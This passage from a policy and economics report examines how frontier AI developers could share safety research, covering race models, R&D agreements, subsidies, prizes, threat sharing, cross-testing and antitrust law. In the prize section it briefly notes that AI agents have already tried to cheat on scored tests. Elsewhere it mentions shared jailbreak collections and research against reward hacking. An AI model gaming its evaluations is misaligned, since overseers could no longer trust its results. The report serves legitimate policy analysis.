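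In the model, the laggard gives up its research because the leader's discoveries are useful to it. A safety method with a high alignment tax would not be useful to it, so pure safety results would probably be a weak incentive for restraint. Dual-use results would be more attractive, and the leader would lose less of its advantage by sharing older ones.

Automated researchers would give a leader more discoveries to share, and frequent discoveries are one of the conditions that favour a bargain. But they could also bring the breakthrough closer, leaving the laggard less time to benefit from cooperation. If the leader alone had automated researchers, it might get so far ahead before any agreement that it no longer wanted one.

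Cheap research also makes a laggard harder to keep out. Even a state with no chance of winning gains from research if

*ν* × (*α*/2) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

is greater than the cost of a period's research plus the state's own expected accident losses. Here *ν* is the chance of a discovery, *α* is the value of a discovery per period, which the two states split once both have it, and *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. In the example, *ν* is 0.4, *δ* is 0.95 and research costs 1, so a hopeless laggard keeps going if *α* is above 0.33. If agents cut the cost of research to 0.1, it keeps going if *α* is above 0.09.

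Agents could also make cheating easier to hide. Stafford and Trager expect the leader to notice large-scale cheating because the laggard would have to hire people and acquire resources. A laggard using AI agents would not need to hire many people, although it would still need chips. In the model, the bargain can hold despite some secret research, particularly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

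### When only cautious developers adopt safety results

Even a safety result that doesn't help anyone improve capabilities can change which developer leads. One argument from 2026 is that, without regulation, cautious developers will adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless developers ignore them and pull ahead. Their lead would then grow, because more capable developers attract more investment and have better AI systems to help with research. More safety research could therefore make it more likely that a reckless developer builds the most powerful system.

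The conclusion depends on how much a measure reduces risk relative to the delay it causes. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to win, and only the winner deploys its system. The cautious developer's system has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the reckless developer's has a 40 percent risk, so the overall risk is 30 percent. A new measure halves the cautious developer's risk but delays it by four months. By Gan's figure for the value of a head start, that delay lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 43 percent. The overall risk still falls to 27 percent, even though the reckless developer ignores the measure.

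If the measure cut the cautious developer's risk only from 20 to 18 percent, the same delay would raise the overall risk to about 31 percent. A measure that halved the developer's risk would also do more harm than good if it took more than about nine months. The argument therefore holds for slow measures that offer little protection, but not for safety research in general.

This does not hold for a result that developers can adopt without any tradeoff. If only the cautious developer used such a method and it halved that developer's risk, neither developer would gain a lead and the overall risk would fall to 25 percent. If both used it, the overall risk would fall to 15 percent, provided they did not respond by taking more risk elsewhere.

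Some shared results help cautious developers catch up. If safeguards put a cautious developer four months behind a reckless one, a version that takes only one month would raise the cautious developer's chance of winning from 43 to 48 percent. The reckless developer would gain nothing because it has no safeguards to speed up.

The other premises are also uncertain. Cautious developers may not be slower overall, since customers sometimes pay for trustworthy models and, even on this argument, the leading developers have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. A reckless developer may also struggle to keep its lead when rivals can copy a new capability within months.

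Reckless developers plausibly adopt less safety research, which makes dual-use results more troubling. If developers share everything, the reckless ones may use the results that make their models more capable, while their competitors adopt the burdensome safeguards.

Regulation could make every developer adopt those safeguards, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation is hard to apply across borders. A government may also hesitate to regulate its own developers if it fears falling behind a foreign rival. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already make that argument.

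## Agreements and funding for shared safety research

Developers may do too little safety research because each waits for its rivals' results, or because most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay for it. Joint research can correct free-riding, while subsidies or prizes can pay developers for benefits they don't otherwise capture. Developers may also ignore good results that already exist. A law that makes every developer adopt a safeguard addresses that problem, but it doesn't pay anyone to invent one.

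### Why firms that plan research together may do more of it

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) contains the classic economic model of joint research. Two firms that sell the same product each choose an amount of research, *x*, and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost of making each item by 1 and its rival's by the spillover rate *θ*. Each further unit of research costs more than the last.

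After the research, firm *i* produces

[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *θ*) × *xᵢ* + (2*θ* − 1) × *xⱼ*] / 3*b*.

Here *a* is the price at which customers stop buying, *A* is the cost of making one item before any research, and *b* is how fast the price falls as output grows. A firm earns more when it produces more, so the last term shows how the rival's research affects the firm. Each unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's costs, which adds 2*θ*, but also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which subtracts 1.

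When the spillover rate is below one-half, each firm's research hurts the other, so firms that maximise their joint profit do less of it than firms acting alone. Above one-half, each firm's research helps the other. A firm acting alone ignores that benefit, whereas firms that plan together count it and do more. If *a* − *A* is 10, *b* is 1 and *x* units of research cost *x*², each firm does the following amounts:

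| Spillover rate | Research by a firm acting alone | Research by a firm in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

An agreement can also raise the spillover rate. In a correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that firms inside a research agreement learn more from each other than firms outside one, and that a rate of 1 represents perfect communication, as in a shared laboratory. In the example, two firms increase their research from 2.6 units each to 4 when they sign an agreement that raises the rate from 0.2 to 1.

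### What a shared catastrophe changes

The threshold of one-half exists because research helps a developer take sales from its rivals. Research that only prevents a catastrophe doesn't do this, so in the earlier model of a shared catastrophe, planning together increases research at every spillover rate. This is true even with no spillovers, because each developer's research makes its own system less likely to harm the others.

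If customers reward the safer developer, an agreement again increases research only when the spillover rate is above a threshold. Developers that plan together ignore this reward because one developer's gain is another's loss, so they have one less reason to do research. For three developers and the customer reward used earlier (*m* = 0.08), the threshold is about 0.17. An agreement is therefore most useful for research on rare catastrophes, and it could reduce research on everyday reliability, where competition already works fairly well.

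Agreements to share safety research depend on developers keeping their promises. A developer could send its weaker researchers to a joint project or hold back its best ideas. Automated research may be easier to police, since partners can count the chips and agent-hours each contributes. For example, three developers could each pay for a fixed amount of computing power and let a joint team run agents on open models. The team could give the agents different directions to explore, which would reduce duplication. But if one programme supplied everyone's methods, a mistake in those methods could affect every developer's systems.

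### Subsidies and prizes

Even developers that plan together consider only the harm to themselves. If together they would bear a tenth of the total harm from a catastrophe, they would stop doing research when the hazard was still ten times the level that is best for society. A subsidy covering 90 percent of their research costs would correct this. Without an agreement, three developers would need a subsidy of about 97 percent, because each would also ignore the harm to the other two.

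A subsidy for each unit of research makes a developer's next unit cheaper, so it avoids the crowding out that a public institute's free results can cause. However, it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. At a 90 percent subsidy, a developer would have a strong incentive to relabel product work as safety research, and some work, such as research against reward hacking, could legitimately qualify as both.

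Existing funding is modest. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the forum and its partner, the AI Safety Fund, have allocated more than $10 million to research, including a test of models' virology skills. Ten million dollars would pay for about 200 of the larger agent searches described earlier, at an estimated $48,000 each.

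Prizes may suit automated research, because agents do best on problems with a clear score. A funder could also make publication a condition of the prize. In the earlier example where a rival was unlikely to adopt a method against a rare disaster, a prize of more than $6 million would persuade the developer to publish. But prizes give entrants a reason to cheat, and agents have already tried to. The funder would need to keep the test private, limit each entrant to a few attempts and have people check the winning method.

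### Rules for results that developers leave unused

More research funding does not help if a good method already exists and developers avoid it because it slows them down. If a rule requires every developer to use the method, none of them falls behind the others by using it.

American lawmakers have proposed rules that could have this effect. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and have outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that in November, Trahan published a revised outline of another bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for safeguards. States could generally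 still enforce laws that protect people at least as well.

Requiring a result, such as passing a test, is safer than requiring a particular method. For example, a law requiring the method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 would have burdened developers for no benefit. An upcoming rule can also encourage developers to keep their best methods secret until it takes effect, so lawmakers might combine the rule with a prize for early publication.

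### Sharing threats through the Frontier Model Forum

Current agreements mostly cover warnings and test results, while developers share training methods mainly by publishing them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement that lets its members exchange three types of information in confidence: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as the people behind an attack; and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives weapons development, cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples of these capabilities.

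About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks, along with improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could help with biological or cyber attacks. The protocols, guidance and datasets are closer to methods, but they concern misuse more than training a model to be honest. The forum doesn't report how much members shared or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

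The agreement fits the economic argument for sharing. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models threatens all of them, and a private warning reveals little about how the sender builds its models. The forum now plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) sees the restriction to released models as a weakness because the tests could not catch problems before the public had access. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that the companies may have feared that testing unreleased models would draw regulators' attention.

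Unlike publishing a test, cross-testing lets a developer learn about its model's flaws without seeing the rival's questions. The developer cannot train on those questions, so the test stays useful. However, the developer does not learn how to fix the flaws.

The two companies later negotiated a more formal, legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Reports differ on the outcome. Rai wrote on September 22 that the talks were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cited reporting that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The headline of The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test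 Each Other's AI*, also suggests that they never signed.

Ehsan identifies two obstacles that could have stopped such a deal. A tester that can question a model at length could use the answers for distillation, although a ban on keeping data would reduce this risk if the companies could enforce it. A written warning from a rival also creates legal evidence. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that a company that released a model despite such a warning would face enormous liability. That liability would make developers take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason not to ask for any. Ehsan argues that compulsory testing would solve this second problem, since no developer could avoid the evidence by declining to be tested.

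### The 2026 talks and the White House Accord

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's account of a Bloomberg report. Lehane gave no details of what the companies were working on (InfoCom, *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026), so the talks are not yet evidence that rivals share methods.

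Two weeks later, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They could share safety methods at those meetings, but the accord does not require them to.

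The accord is closer to a voluntary adoption rule than to a research agreement. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

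Auditors who work for several developers could also carry knowledge between them. To prevent this, developers have discussed having staff watch evaluators who work inside the company and barring those evaluators from working at a rival at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such limits protect trade secrets, but they also stop an evaluator from telling one developer that another has already solved the same problem.

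### What antitrust law allows

American developers also worry that cooperation could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. When an agreement fixes prices, divides markets or restricts output, courts usually condemn it without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

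d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model gives an economic reason for treating research differently from output. At a spillover rate of 0.8 in the earlier example, firms that agree only on research produce 10.4 units between them, compared with 8.8 if they agree on nothing. If they also agree on output, they do even more research but produce only 8.4 units, and customers pay more.

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge. A developer may still avoid it because an investigation or lawsuit would be expensive. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, since a court could treat it as a restriction on output. A developer that pauses on its own faces little legal risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements. The same reasoning suggests that a developer can publish a safety method for everyone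 without an exemption, so antitrust law does little to explain why methods stay secret.

Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The change would allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
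- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a planned project before they begin.

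Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough. Their safe harbours covered firms with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, or research with at least three independent competitors, and Felstead doubts that frontier developers would qualify. Guidance also cannot stop private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

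### Whether developers need an exemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety, while Lehane says OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need one. They may partly be talking about different things. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which is much harder to defend legally than sharing test results.

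Officials have mostly sided with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was enough and offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not ban it. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any guidelines by July. The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance in October.

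Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption, narrower than a general waiver, for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Lawmakers have reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. As of late November, they still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. The exemption would protect the kind of warnings that the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange. It might not cover a joint project to develop training methods, although the existing law on cooperative research could.

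### Whether safety cooperation shelters incumbents

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Lawmakers and regulators have raised similar concerns about an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Both Gomez and the companies asking for the waiver have a commercial interest in the matter.

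AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* explains that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model is allowed onto the market. A closed group can also give its members something outsiders lack. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure, received exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any public one.

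*Incumbent Advantage*, from the same newsletter, AI Central, also argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord into law, the companies that signed it would already have the required teams and auditors, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay for them. A rule could reduce this burden by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier. The June draft does this by applying only to the largest frontier developers.

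The worry is much weaker for methods that developers publish openly, because smaller companies can use those without joining anything. Sharing only within a closed group is also less safe than sharing with everyone. If two of the three developers in the shared-catastrophe model share everything with each other and the third gets nothing, the average hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 if all three share. The excluded developer's system accounts for half of the remaining hazard, so the members would make themselves safer by letting that developer in, even if it contributed no research.
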